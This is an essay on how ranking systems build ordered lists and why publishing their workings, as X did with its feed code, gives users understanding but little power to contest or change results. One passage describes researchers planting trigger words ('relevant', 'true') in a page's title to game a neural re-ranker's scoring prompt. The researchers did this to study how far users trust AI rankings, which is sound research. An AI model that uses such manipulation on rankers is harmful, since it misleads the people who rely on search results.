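# Transparency and recourse in ranking systems: why seeing how a list was made is not the same as being able to change it

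## How a ranked list is made and what it means to answer for it

A ranking system is software that orders a large collection and shows someone the top of the list. Search engines rank web pages, social networks rank posts, marketplaces rank products, and hiring tools rank people. The companies that operate these systems increasingly publish how the ordering works. For example, the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reports that the social network X released the code behind its "For You" feed in January 2026, ten days after its owner, Elon Musk, promised to.

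Transparency is information about how a system works or why it gave a particular result. Recourse is the power to have a result or the system itself changed. A shopkeeper whose store has slid to the fourth page of results may understand exactly why and still have nobody to complain to. Whether transparency leads to recourse depends partly on engineering, because several separate stages produce the list, and partly on what it means for a company to answer for it.

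### One request, stage by stage

A shopper searches a marketplace of one million listings for "waterproof walking boots", and ten listings appear a moment later. The software produces this short list from the full collection through a sequence of stages called a ranking pipeline.

The million listings are the corpus, the collection from which a list can be drawn. The operator decides what belongs in it through rules about who may sell what and the software that collects and indexes the items. No query will bring up a listing that the marketplace has rejected or deleted.

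Retrieval comes next. It is fast, takes little compute, and makes by far the largest cut, keeping 1,000 of the million listings. Some retrieval systems use a word-matching formula such as BM25, which gives a text a higher score when it contains the query's words, especially the rarer ones. Others use embeddings. A model turns every listing into a string of numbers ahead of time, turns the query into another, and picks the listings whose numbers are closest to the query's. Either method can miss relevant listings. For example, word matching would miss a listing for "rainproof hiking shoes" because it shares no words with the shopper's query.

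Designers tune this stage to let in irrelevant items rather than leave out relevant ones, because later stages can remove the irrelevant items, as *A Comprehensive Review on Harnessing Large Language Models* (2025) explains. But re-ranking cannot bring back a relevant item that retrieval missed, a limit that *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) describes as a "recall ceiling". For this request, the rainproof shoes can no longer appear in the list. Engineers chose a matching method and a cut-off number that excluded the shoes, but nobody made a decision about the shoes in particular.

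The 1,000 survivors form the candidate pool, and the ranker gives each of them a score. In a shop the score might be the predicted chance of a sale. In the documentation for its feed, X (2026) describes something more elaborate. A model predicts, for each post, the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it and so on, across fifteen possible actions. The score is a weighted sum,

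$$\text{score} = \sum_i w_i \, P(\text{action}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight the company attaches to action $i$. Likes and reposts have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones.

An invented example shows how much the weights affect the order. Suppose a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −100. Post A has a 10% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a reply and a 0.05% chance of a report, so it scores 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.15. Post B has chances of 5%, 3% and 0.1%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.25 and ranks first. If the company cuts the weight of a reply from 10 to 2, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.01, so the order flips even though the posts and predictions are the same. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature from the system and lets the model learn relevance from users' behavior. But the model supplies only the probabilities. The company still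 chooses how much a reply counts relative to a report, whether its staff set the number by hand or tune it by experiment.

Many pipelines add a re-ranker, a slower and more accurate model that works only on the best-scoring items. *WSDM Cup 2026 Multilingual Retrieval* (2026) describes a small pipeline that retrieves 2,000 documents with BM25, uses embeddings to cut them to 1,000, and then has a language model judge only the top 20 against the query. Documents 21 to 1,000 keep the order they already had, so if the best document is in 25th place, the language model never scores it. Commercial operators also use re-ranking to apply business policy directly to the order, pursuing aims besides relevance. *E2E-GRec* (2025) lists diversity, fairness and monetization among these aims.

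Late-stage filters hide, demote or rebalance items among the candidates or in the finished list. Before scoring, X removes duplicates, old posts, posts from accounts the user has blocked and posts containing words the user has muted. After selection, it removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore. So the user decides some of these removals and the company decides the rest.

The last step is display. Designers decide how many items fit on the screen, where the advertisements go and what sits above the list. These choices can affect what people click. The Pew Research Center found that Americans clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI-written summary and in 15% when it did not, as reported in TheWrap's *Google's AI Summaries Have Chopped Article Clicks Down by Half*. The searches that trigger a summary may differ from those that don't, so the summary may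 not explain the whole gap. Our shopper's page has room for ten listings. She can scroll to the other candidates unless a filter has removed them, but she cannot reach the rainproof shoes.

Operators could avoid most of this by running their best model on every item, but that would take too long. If the model needs a thousandth of a second per item, a thousand items take one second and a million take almost seventeen minutes. More machines shorten the wait, but the operator pays for them on every request. In 2023 Twitter, now X, reported that its pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day, each time drawing about 1,500 posts from a pool of hundreds of millions. A run took under 1.5 seconds on average but used 220 seconds of processor time. X has since replaced the models, but the constraint remains. *Beyond Single-Score Ranking* (2026) gives the same reason for splitting the work in two, which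 is that precise models cannot feasibly score millions of documents. On Twitter's numbers, retrieval let through fewer than one post in a hundred thousand, so the least computationally demanding part of the system excluded nearly all posts.

### Position bias

Position bias is the tendency of readers to favor higher-ranked items regardless of relevance. Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) point out in *All Eyes on the Ranker* that this bias turns minor differences in relevance into large differences in attention. An item's exposure is the share of readers' attention it gets, which researchers estimate from its place in the list. *Equity vs. Equality* (2026) separates position bias from selection bias, which occurs because people cannot examine an item that the list never shows them. Position bias affects a pair of boots in ninth place, and selection bias affects the rainproof shoes,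 which the list leaves out.

Position bias is hard to measure because good items tend to be near the top already. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) reports that on a platform for one-off work shifts, the chance that someone marks a job as a favorite falls by about 10 percentage points between first and sixteenth place. But the platform had not randomized the order, so part of that drop may be because better jobs came first.

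The travel site Expedia experimentally varied the order of its hotel listings, and Ursu (2018) analyzed the results in *The Power of Rankings*. Position affected which hotels people looked at, but not whether they booked a hotel once they were looking at it. This suggests that a low-ranked item is chosen less often mainly because few people look at it, and hardly at all because those who look think less of it.

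"Bias" may be an unfair word for what the readers are doing. Ma (2026), in *Bayesian Rational Search Engine User*, models a reader who knows that the order carries some information and who must spend a little effort to inspect each item. It is sensible for that reader to start at the top and stop early. In this model, the more informative the ranking, the sooner people stop, and the less the operator learns about lower items that deserved promotion. The experiments in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings* find that people favor higher items both because looking further takes effort and because they believe higher means better. Ursu had attributed the Expedia effect to effort alone. The cause hardly matters to the seller in ninth place, but it matters for judging the operator, because if readers take the order as a sign of quality, the operator is in effect vouching for it.

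### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) asked whether the European Union's institutions were accountable to anyone. He found that the word "accountability" had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed defining it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, an ombudsman or a journalist. For a ranking system, the actor is usually the company that operates it.

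Scholars disagree about the last element. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens agrees with those who say that sanctions must be possible, because that possibility distinguishes being held to account from giving out information voluntarily. He then replaces "sanctions" with the milder "consequences" to include ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get things put right.

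Transparency fails even the looser test. Bovens says it does not amount to accountability, since it need not involve scrutiny by any specific forum. X's code release covers explanation, and arguably only half of that, because the definition requires the actor to justify its conduct as well as describe it, and publishing a formula's weights does not justify them. X's obligation to explain itself is also weak, because Musk imposed it on himself. X released the code to the public at large, which gives nobody the standing to demand an answer or penalize a bad one. Any pressure on X to answer for its feed comes from elsewhere, such as the European Union's Digital Services Act, which, as Rezk and colleagues note, treats search and ranking systems as sources of systemic risk and requires ongoing assessment. Bovens still calls open information a very important prerequisite, because a forum needs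 information to know what to ask.

The gap between seeing how a list was made and being able to change it existed in university league tables before it did in feeds. The publisher US News lists the factors in its ranking with their weights, such as 22% for graduation and retention. Yuan, Stoyanovich and Dasgupta (2022) observe in *Rankers, Rankees, & Rankings* that neither the universities nor the students who rely on the table can validate or modify that methodology. A student who cares more about teaching than research can read the weights but can't change them.

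The US government's antitrust case against Google's search business had every element on Bovens's list. Google had to defend its conduct in court, witnesses faced cross-examination, and a judge ruled. The remedies opinion, reprinted in *Antitrust* (Picker 2025), provides for a six-year final judgment and a technical committee to help enforce it. But the case was about monopoly, and it gave the owner of a badly ranked website no way to get the page moved. Accountability can therefore exist without recourse for those being ranked. People can also sometimes change a ranking when nobody has to answer for it. Bovens distinguishes accountability from participation, in which people contribute their preferences to a decision that nobody has to justify afterward. A mute button is closer to participation because it changes the user's feed without anyone at the company having to explain anything.

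Bovens also describes the problem of many hands, in which outsiders cannot work out who inside an organization contributed what. A ranking pipeline has this problem built in, since different teams may run retrieval, the ranker and the spam rules. One answer is to hold the organization as a whole responsible, as courts often do, but this only establishes who must answer for the list, not which stage needs repair.

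### Contest, correct and reshape

Recourse takes different forms depending on what the person wants changed. Contesting means challenging a particular result before someone who must answer and can overturn it. Correcting means getting wrong data, a wrong label or a faulty component fixed. Reshaping means changing how future lists come out, through settings, a different ranker or a change of rules. The examples below are illustrative, except for the muted keyword, which X offers.

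| | Search result | Feed | Job shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest | A hotel owner asks a reviewer to restore a page that the search engine removed as spam | A user appeals after the platform hides her post as violent | A rejected applicant asks a recruiter with the power to reinstate her to look again |
| Correct | The engine fixes an entry that shows an open hotel as closed | The platform repairs the classifier that mistakes surgery photographs for gore | The employer fixes a CV reader that recorded six years' experience as one |
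| Reshape | A searcher sorts by date instead of relevance | A user mutes a keyword, and posts containing it drop out before scoring | The employer stops marking applicants down for gaps between jobs |

One form of recourse does not guarantee another. The reviewer may restore the surgeon's post while the classifier keeps hiding similar ones. The employer may correct the applicant's record, but if that only moves her from 400th place to 350th, she still misses a shortlist of ten.

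Machine-learning researchers use "recourse" more narrowly, usually in the phrase "algorithmic recourse", to mean changes a person could make to their own data to get a better result. A tool of this kind might tell the applicant that a forklift license would have put her on the shortlist. That could be worth knowing, but the employer's system stays as it was. Without the adjective, recourse means the broader power. When Rezk and colleagues invited 21 participants to examine search rankings in workshops, the participants asked for recourse in this broader sense and also wanted to see the whole pipeline.

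### Who might need it

The people who read a ranked list, such as shoppers, recruiters and users scrolling a feed, have the most obvious interest in it. The people affected by their place in the list also have an interest, including job applicants and sellers, who have to complain on behalf of their listings. The public has a stake too, including people who never ran the search and do not appear in it. Earlier audits, which Rezk and colleagues summarize, found that image searches for "CEO" returned mostly pictures of white men, and the impression this leaves spreads beyond the person who searched. In *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) argue that designers should account for non-users as well as users, content producers and platforms. The platform also has interests, but it already controls the pipeline and needs no recourse against it.

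These parties have very unequal power. A hiring manager, as Yuan and colleagues point out, may both design the ranking formula and read the list it produces, while the applicant can neither inspect nor evaluate it. Universities are somewhat better off, since they can make educated guesses about which data to report. The parties' interests also conflict. If a page has only ten places, a seller who wins an appeal pushes out another seller who took no part in it, and the shopper may end up better or worse off. The public usually has no particular result to contest, so it depends on a change in the rules or on a forum willing to act on its behalf.

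## What people do when they can see a ranking but cannot change it

Few people who depend on a ranked list ever see inside the pipeline that produced it. In November and December 2025, Rezk and colleagues at the universities of Glasgow and Strathclyde let 21 people look inside one. They built a small search engine themselves, so they would know exactly how it worked, and recorded what the participants noticed, missed and asked for.

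### The Glasgow workshops

The researchers recruited through campus posters and mailing lists and picked 21 of 32 applicants, aiming for a mix of ages and backgrounds. Most were under 35, and their occupations ranged from undergraduate to retired educator. They needed no knowledge of AI. Each got £40 for attending one of three workshops, which had four, nine and eight participants and lasted two and a half hours.

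A workshop began with a practice audit in which the group compared TikTok's help pages with Article 27(1) of the EU's Digital Services Act. The article requires platforms to explain the parameters of their recommender systems in plain language and to offer ways of changing them. Participants then wrote down what mattered to them in search results. They mentioned relevance most often, followed by freedom from bias.

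Participants then did four tasks, all on a snapshot of English-language Wikipedia. In Task 1 they searched for "famous doctor" using BM25, the word-matching formula. The researchers had chosen a query that word matching handles badly, and the top ten results were mostly pages that happened to share a word with it. BM25 scored 0.09 on NDCG, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant items are near the top of the list. That score was based on the lead author's own judgments of relevance. In Task 2 MonoT5, a neural re-ranker that estimates how well each document's meaning fits the query, reordered BM25's first 100 results and scored 1.

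Participants thought MonoT5 had understood what they meant and was working as intended, though they criticized the balance of its list. One note read, "All dead? All men? Mostly, but not all European." They had been harsher about BM25, but mostly attributed its failures to mechanical limits.

In Task 3, participants could now switch between the two rankers, which the interface labeled "Generic Keyword Search" and "AI-Powered Ranking". They could also see and filter by the country each article concerned, the country of its sources, its page views and the languages it was available in. An "auto-fairness" button evened out the results across the same metadata. The researchers asked participants to write down what they expected each control to do before they tried it and then, afterward, what it had done.

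The additions helped people see patterns of bias. But participants often said the controls acted too late or at the wrong level of the pipeline, and one compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". This is technically right, since a filter can only rebalance what the earlier stages let through. The controls also covered only the categories the researchers had built into them. Gender was not among the metadata, so no setting of the auto-fairness button could address the concern of the participant who had asked "All men?"

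Participants also stuck notes on a diagram of the pipeline to mark where they wanted more information or more control. Across the workshops, the researchers counted 20 comments asking for user control, 18 about where the corpus came from, and 9 about recourse mechanisms such as a way to report harmful results. One participant with experience in education explained the interest in sources by recalling teaching students to check who had made a website. A page full of awful claims about Nelson Mandela had turned out to come from the Ku Klux Klan.

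### The planted biography

Task 4 went back to the plain interface. Participants searched for "Tylenol", the painkiller brand, and MonoT5 returned five results. One was the Wikipedia biography of Helen Keaney, which normally ranked 17th. The researchers had added the words "Tylenol", "relevant" and "true" to its title and snippet. The first word tied the page to the query. The other two exploited MonoT5's scoring prompt, which makes the model sensitive to those words. The researchers showed only five results so that the irrelevant page would be easier to spot.

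Participants accepted the list at first, and the results were described in one note as "quite relevant". They grew suspicious of the biography only after the facilitators had prompted them several times to look at individual results. One wondered whether the snippet was a hallucination, and another suspected a publicity stunt. When the researchers revealed what they had done, participants said they had overestimated the AI.

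Rezk and colleagues think that the trust MonoT5 had earned in the earlier tasks made people less critical. They may be right, but the workshops cannot distinguish this from ordinary skimming. Every participant had already watched MonoT5 do well, and no comparison group saw the doctored list without that experience or with the keyword label. The repeated prompting also hinted that something was wrong, so the eventual discovery is weak evidence of what people would catch on their own. Task 4 removed the metadata and the switch between rankers, so we don't know whether the extra visibility of Task 3 would have helped. Still, the participants had come to audit a search engine and had just practiced doing so, yet they at first missed an out-of-place comedian among five results. An operator that relies on users to report bad results can therefore miss those that look plausible.

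### A gap more than an illusion

The researchers inferred from Task 3 that transparency without effective recourse "risked creating an illusion of accountability", in which users can diagnose problems but cannot contest or correct them.

But an illusion is a false belief, and the participants do not seem to have held one. The person who talked about tape knew that the controls did not reach the problem. Others said that seeing more of the system made them more aware of the imbalance of power between themselves and the provider. The workshops document a gap between what people could see and what they could do, and the frustration this caused. To show an illusion, Rezk and colleagues would have had to ask people whether they believed the operator must answer to them, and then vary how much they were shown while leaving their actual power the same.

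Rezk and colleagues' participants were also better placed than the public to notice disclosure without control, because they had spent the first part of the session on a law that pairs the two. But they had little at stake, since the researchers chose the queries and nobody in the room needed a famous doctor or had a page in the ranking. The researchers say future work should include content creators and marginalized communities. The study recruited only 21 people, all on one campus, so its counts of comments can indicate what users might raise but not how common any view is.

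The gap is common, however. In *Behind the Feed*, Guo and Wei (2026) collected 210 "transparency cues" from the mobile apps of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, X and LinkedIn. They counted any interface element that discloses or explains a platform's decision or offers a way to act on it. They judged that 82% of the cues helped users understand what was going on, while 5% offered a way to contest a decision. Of the 114 cues about recommendation and ranking, two offered a way to contest a decision. More than half of all cues allowed no direct action.

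Guo and Wei found that 29% of the cues in these apps let people act on a particular item, for instance by hiding it, and 11% let them set preferences. But only 9% made clear how far an action would reach or how long it would last. Experiments that compare such buttons with placebo buttons can test whether the real ones have any effect. Guo and Wei treat their numbers as snapshots because platforms change their interfaces constantly and show different versions to different people.

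People who can see a little of a system but cannot change it still try to get a better result from it. *Is This Not Enough?* (2026) describes how applicants deal with the software that Canada's immigration department uses to sort visitor-visa applications. The government has published an impact assessment of the system, but it is of little use to applicants, who encounter the system as refusals, delays and official jargon. So they work out explanations together in online communities and try to match the criteria they think officials apply. They know they are guessing, so this too is a gap rather than an illusion. Their guesses can encourage applicants to present themselves strategically or even misrepresent their circumstances, which gives officers more to verify and may slow down later applications.

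### Experiments that measure false understanding

Psychologists can test whether people understand something as well as they think they do. They ask people to rate their understanding of, say, a zipper, explain in detail how it works, and then rate their understanding again. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts the classic experiments by Rozenblit and Keil, in which people's confidence fell sharply once they tried to explain. The supplement to *The Human Black-Box* describes the same test applied to decisions, with a target of 400 respondents, some asked about a human decision-maker and the others about an algorithm. The study found that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones, although they can see inside neither. A human reviewer may therefore reassure people for reasons unrelated to how well the review works.

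Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, studied a case closer to a platform that publishes its workings. They found that people who believe they can get an explanation of an algorithm feel that they understand it, even if they never open the explanation. They argue that access to an explanation makes people feel empowered, which gives them a false sense of understanding. People may then rely on the algorithm's output without good grounds. The effect's strength depended on the target of the explanation and on whether people thought the explanation would help them use the algorithm more effectively.

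If this holds for feeds, a "why am I seeing this?" link could affect people who never tap it. That would matter because Guo and Wei found that 82% of cues sit away from the content they concern, typically two taps away if they are in a menu and five if they are in a policy page. Most users presumably know they could read such pages but have never done so.

However, the experiments measured understanding and reliance, and a person who wrongly thinks she understands her feed may not think the company is accountable to her. Empowerment is closer to that belief, since it is a feeling about what one can do. There seems to be no direct replication, and the related evidence is mixed.

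*Irresponsible Counselors* summarizes a study in which Chromik and colleagues explained a model's individual decisions to people and then asked them to predict new ones. People felt they understood the model but predicted badly. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 participants looked at visualizations of how an AI system had reached its decisions, with and without explanations written by a language model. The explanations raised perceived understanding by about a third of a point on the rating scale and perceived trust by about a quarter of a point, while the median rating stayed at 4 for both. Both measures are self-reported, so they don't show whether people learned something or only felt that they had.

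In a chess experiment reported in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people solved puzzles with the help of an AI that offered useful explanations, empty ones that sounded like explanations, or none. Those who got empty explanations were about as satisfied as those who got useful ones, but scored lower on the puzzles. However, empty explanations were not significantly more satisfying than none, which is evidence against the idea that the mere presence of an explanation comforts people. One possible reason is that people without explanations were interrupted less, which may have pleased them too. The follow-up, *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), reviews earlier experiments with empty explanations, and their results are also mixed. In one, empty explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier. In another, they made human moderators seem less biased but had no such effect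 for AI moderators.

The clearest counter-result is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022). Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong, and some saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. The paper argues that people accept wrong answers less often when an explanation makes checking easy. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* similarly argues that the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets users verify the output.

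Differences in how easily people can check an explanation may reconcile much of the evidence. Anyone can trace a highlighted path through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a user who reads that a post appeared "because you liked similar posts" has nothing comparable to check. Guo and Wei found that 83% of the cues that help users understand a decision include no history, log or public record to check it against. Most explanations of rankings are similarly hard to check, so they can raise users' confidence without improving their judgment.

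The phrase "illusion of accountability" predates the Glasgow workshops, and political scientists have tested something close to it. *The Illusion of Accountability* (Kirkland and Harden, 2022) examines laws that require American state legislatures to meet in public. According to the University of Notre Dame's summary, *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry*, voters in states with open meetings were more satisfied, but some respondents were less likely to know which party controlled the lower chamber. Policy tracked public opinion equally well whether meetings were open or closed. Where meetings were open, more interest groups registered, and they gave more to incumbents.

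In this case, people felt better about a system that served them no better, as the Glasgow paper had warned. The evidence is observational, although *Does Transparency Improve Political Representation?* uses the fact that states adopted these laws, and exempted their legislatures from them, at different times. The case also complicates the inference of Rezk and colleagues. Voters were falsely reassured even though they had recourse, since they could vote their legislators out, so a complaints button would not necessarily correct false reassurance caused by openness.

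### Ananny and Crawford's case against seeing as governing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that calls for transparency assume that observing a system produces insight, and that this insight gives observers the knowledge they need to govern the system and hold it accountable. The paper describes ten weaknesses in this reasoning.

People can see how a system works and still not understand it. When Google's Photos app tagged Black people as gorillas, engineers with complete access to the design could not say precisely where the problem arose. Disclosures also go out of date as systems change, so the code X published in January 2026 describes its feed only until the company retrains the model or adjusts the weights. And an organization required to disclose information can release so much that readers never find the part that matters.

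The step from knowing to governing is weak for other reasons. Exposure only changes the behavior of those who can be shamed, and Ananny and Crawford point to data brokers, an industry that has so far withstood calls for openness. Transparency also leaves individuals to find the information and work out what it means. Better explanations or more expert readers could help people get from seeing to knowing, but they don't help with governing, which needs somebody who can compel a change. The participant who complained about tape had already got from seeing to knowing.

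Ananny and Crawford prefer to examine the people and institutions around a system's code as well as the code itself. For a marketplace, this would mean asking what the ranking weights are, who sets them, and who profits from them.

The best reply to this argument accepts most of it but holds that transparency is still necessary. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that accountability "is impossible without some forms of transparency", and takes up the legal scholar Anupam Chander's proposal that outsiders should see an algorithm's inputs and outputs instead of its design. For example, reading MonoT5's code would not have exposed the planted biography, but a record of the page jumping from 17th place after an edit would have. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds that people harmed by an algorithm can hardly win in court without documentation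 of how it works, and that a published impact assessment gives the public specific statements to challenge.

Ananny and Crawford could accept all of this, since they concede that holding a system accountable may require access to its code. The disagreement is about what to demand first, which depends on who receives the information. A court can order a company to hand over documents and then act on them, while a lone user can do neither. *Transparent to whom?* (2018) concludes that algorithms cannot be held accountable without a critical audience. The open-meetings laws did attract an attentive audience, but it consisted of lobbyists. Something similar could happen with rankings, because marketers have a stronger motive than most users to study how a feed assigns scores.

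### Who could be under the illusion

Users are the group most obviously at risk of being misled, and the experiments give some reason to worry about them, especially the many who see that an explanation exists but don't read it. The Glasgow participants' experience suggests that the false impression may not last once people try to use the controls. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* offers one reason it forms, which is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behavior. For example, someone who has learned to mute words and hide posts may feel that she knows how the feed works.

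Regulators could make a different mistake by treating a published document as proof that somebody can use it. A checklist would record Canada's impact assessment as done, even though visa applicants are still guessing. Rezk and colleagues note that expert auditors under the Digital Services Act have discretion over ambiguous terms, which gives platforms an incentive to hire auditors whose benchmarks suit them. A regulator who reads only the audit reports might well believe that platforms are answering for their rankings. This is an inference from incentives, though, and none of these studies measured what officials believe.

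Operators can also be mistaken about how well they understand or have explained their own rankings. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* observes that people tend to stop looking for better explanations once they have one, and that the developers of a learning system may understand its learning rules without understanding the result. A team that can read every weight in its ranker may still not know why a particular post came first. User surveys may not correct the mistake, because the chess players were about as satisfied with empty explanations as with useful ones. A company that relied on such ratings could sincerely believe it had explained its ranking when it had told people nothing they could use.

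## Judging what a disclosure lets an outsider do

A company's disclosure can seem to answer a question without doing so. A reader can check by asking what it lets outsiders do that they could not do before. Sometimes they can do a great deal more, and the case for transparency rests on those disclosures.

### What publication has achieved

People cannot contest a decision that they do not know about, and a demotion is easy to miss. If a platform deletes a post, its author notices. If the platform only stops recommending the post to strangers, which users call shadowbanning, the post stays up but gets fewer replies, which could also happen because readers found it uninteresting. In December 2022 Elon Musk announced a feature that would tell Twitter's users when this had happened to them. Morris (2023) reported a preview of the feature nine months later in *Twitter/X previews what ‘shadowbans’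 will look like*.

In August 2026 X began offering some users a file called "Under the Hood", which lists the labels that limit the reach of their posts. Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) describes the file one programmer downloaded. It showed that in July X's systems had marked 2 of the account's 383 posts as possible spam and hidden them from recommendations to people who did not follow the account. The programmer had already built a tool for detecting shadowbans from outside, but still called the file a major step forward because X had never disclosed this kind of information.

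Outsiders also find errors that nobody inside has a reason to look for. US News publishes figures that universities supply for its league table, along with the weights it gives them. In February 2022 Michael Thaddeus, a mathematician at Columbia University, compared Columbia's figures with other records. Columbia had reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, but Thaddeus counted at most 67% in the class directory. US News dropped Columbia from the table that summer. In September Columbia admitted reporting wrong figures and returned to the table in eighteenth place, down from a tie for second. Thaddeus got the data corrected, though the formula stayed the same. US News probably acted partly because readers would not trust a table built on false figures.

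Publication can also embarrass a company into cleaning up its code. When Twitter released part of its feed code in March 2023, readers found lines that recorded whether a post's author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. Twitter then removed those lines, according to *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, an article from CSMaP, a New York University center that studies social media and politics. Twitter's engineers said they had used the categories only to gather statistics, in which case removing them changed nobody's feed.

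Published code can also expose a policy that the company never announced. Clayton Bax, an independent blogger, read part of the code that X released in August 2026 and described it in Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* (2026). X's check for coordinated spam in replies skips any thread whose first author has fewer than 1,000 followers. It also skips replies from accounts with a high internal reputation score or a grey badge, which X gives to governments and multilateral bodies. Bax considers the follower threshold defensible engineering, because spam under a popular post reaches more people. But a user with 300 followers gets less protection than a celebrity, and nobody outside X could challenge that choice before August because nobody outside knew of it. Bax has since sent X questions about the exemptions, but X does not have to answer them.

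### Reading a disclosure item by item

The cases above depended on different kinds of information, so it helps to list what the company has published and ask four questions about each item. Does it let an outsider predict what the system will do to a given post or person? Can she test the company's account against evidence the company did not select? Does she have enough detail to dispute a result by naming one decision and saying why it is wrong? Can she get anything changed, which requires someone at the company who will act?

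Engineers use "weights" both for the numbers in a ranking formula that set how much a like or a reply counts and for the far larger set of numbers that a model learns in training. A company can publish the first and keep the second private, and headlines about "publishing the weights" rarely make the difference clear. Below, "scoring weights" refers to the first and "model parameters" to the second.

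| Published item | What an outsider can do with it | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Find rules and exemptions, and quote them | Proof that the live system runs the same code |
| Scoring weights | See what the company rewards, and track changes | The predictions that the weights multiply |
| List of signals | Rule out some suspected causes | The size of each signal's effect |
| Model parameters | Run examples through the model and compare scores | The user histories that the live system feeds into it |
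| Training data | Look for bias that the model may have learned | Evidence of what the model did learn |
| Policies | Argue that a decision breaks the company's own rules | Knowledge of which rule the company applied |
| Logs of individual decisions | Name a decision and say what is wrong with it | Someone who must reply |

A seller or job applicant with a grievance mostly needs the last two rows. Researchers and journalists can do more with the other rows. X has published something for most of the rows since 2023, so it is a good company to try the questions on.

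### X's code, from 2023 to August 2026

Twitter's code release of March 2023 drew complaints within days. *Elon Musk’s open-source Twitter code is ‘completely dishonest’ and akin to misinformation* (Robison, 2023) quotes critics who said that the release lacked data vital to understanding it. CSMaP explains that the release included the code, but that key parameters, the trained model and the data were missing or abstracted. A document in the release gave scoring weights: a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author answered 75.

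For a while, an outsider could at least say what Twitter rewarded. But platforms often adjust such weights, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* warned that the table would stay useful only if Twitter kept it up to date. Twitter had already revised it once by then. According to Social Media Today, the regular updates Musk had promised never followed.

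In January 2026 X released the code of a new ranker based on Grok, the language model from Musk's AI company xAI. Musk promised to release the code again every four weeks with notes on what had changed, PPC Land reported. This time X withheld the scoring weights, citing security. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). He said such releases give "a pretense that they're being transparent" and wrongly suggest that outsiders could use them for auditing or oversight.

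Two other researchers told Engadget what they needed but did not have. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a doctoral researcher at the University of Graz, simulates social networks to compare ways of ranking posts. Lazzaroni had X's code but not the model it runs, so the simulation could not include X's feed. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may stay biased whatever other rules X applies.

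Users were already making predictions, and one post with more than 350,000 views advised people that X would reward those who "conversate". Thickstun said nobody could draw such conclusions from what X had released. One of the few firm facts in the release was that the feed discarded posts more than a day old, but by December, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, the limit was 48 hours.

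X added a small pre-trained model in May 2026 and what it described as a pipeline that outsiders could run from end to end. Much of the surrounding code still did not work. Roberg (2026), in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, found that the code referred to more than sixty named values, including the scoring weights for likes and reports, in a file X had left out.

X's release of 13 August 2026 made the public codebase 10 to 15 times larger and included the filters, the model configuration and the scoring weights. Keith Coleman, X's head of product, described the release in an interview with TechCrunch, which is quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Thickstun's criticism came before this release, and the part about scoring weights no longer applies.

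*What's missing* (2026), an anonymous checklist of the repository's contents, records that X withheld the live model parameters, the advertising auction, the method for compiling a user's history of actions, and several of the cut-offs at which a safety rule takes effect. X did include a trained model of roughly three gigabytes, but Bax points out that X's documentation describes the production model as having more layers, without giving its size.

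So an outsider can now run a ranker, but not the one that orders the feed. Suppose she feeds a hundred posts to the small model and gets a different order from the one in the app. The cause could be the larger model, a difference between the public code and the live code, or her incomplete guess at the user's history, and she can't tell which. Bax makes the same point about the spam code, which nobody outside X can compare with the code X runs.

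X also held back the prompts, the written instructions that tell a language model how to recognize coordinated spam. According to a comment in the code, this is to make the system harder to game. The Knight Institute had argued in 2023 that the risk of gaming is no argument against transparency in principle. The rest of the procedure is public. The model proposes a set of spam posts, and fixed checks then throw out the result if, for example, it contains only one post or the thread's author has already replied to the suspect. If the result passes, X sets the reply's ranking score to zero and attaches a label. An outsider can therefore see every part of the process except the standard the model applies, which is what a wrongly accused user would most want to dispute.

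In defending the release, X said it wanted people "to be able to answer for themselves" whether a platform limits their reach, whether the system is fair and why they see particular content. Coleman suggested that users could put these questions to a language model, along with the source code and their own account data. This is more plausible than it would have been in 2023. The August release has 370,523 lines, which almost nobody will read unaided, but Peter Mick, an X user, reads each update with the help of the AI model Claude and posts what has changed.

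Mick's records show that regular publication let an outsider document each step as X made one scoring penalty 29% heavier in under four months. The penalty lowers a post's score according to the model's estimate of how likely the reader is to tap "not interested". Its weight was −43.2 in August and −55.72 in early December, with three other values in between, while a like was worth 0.708.

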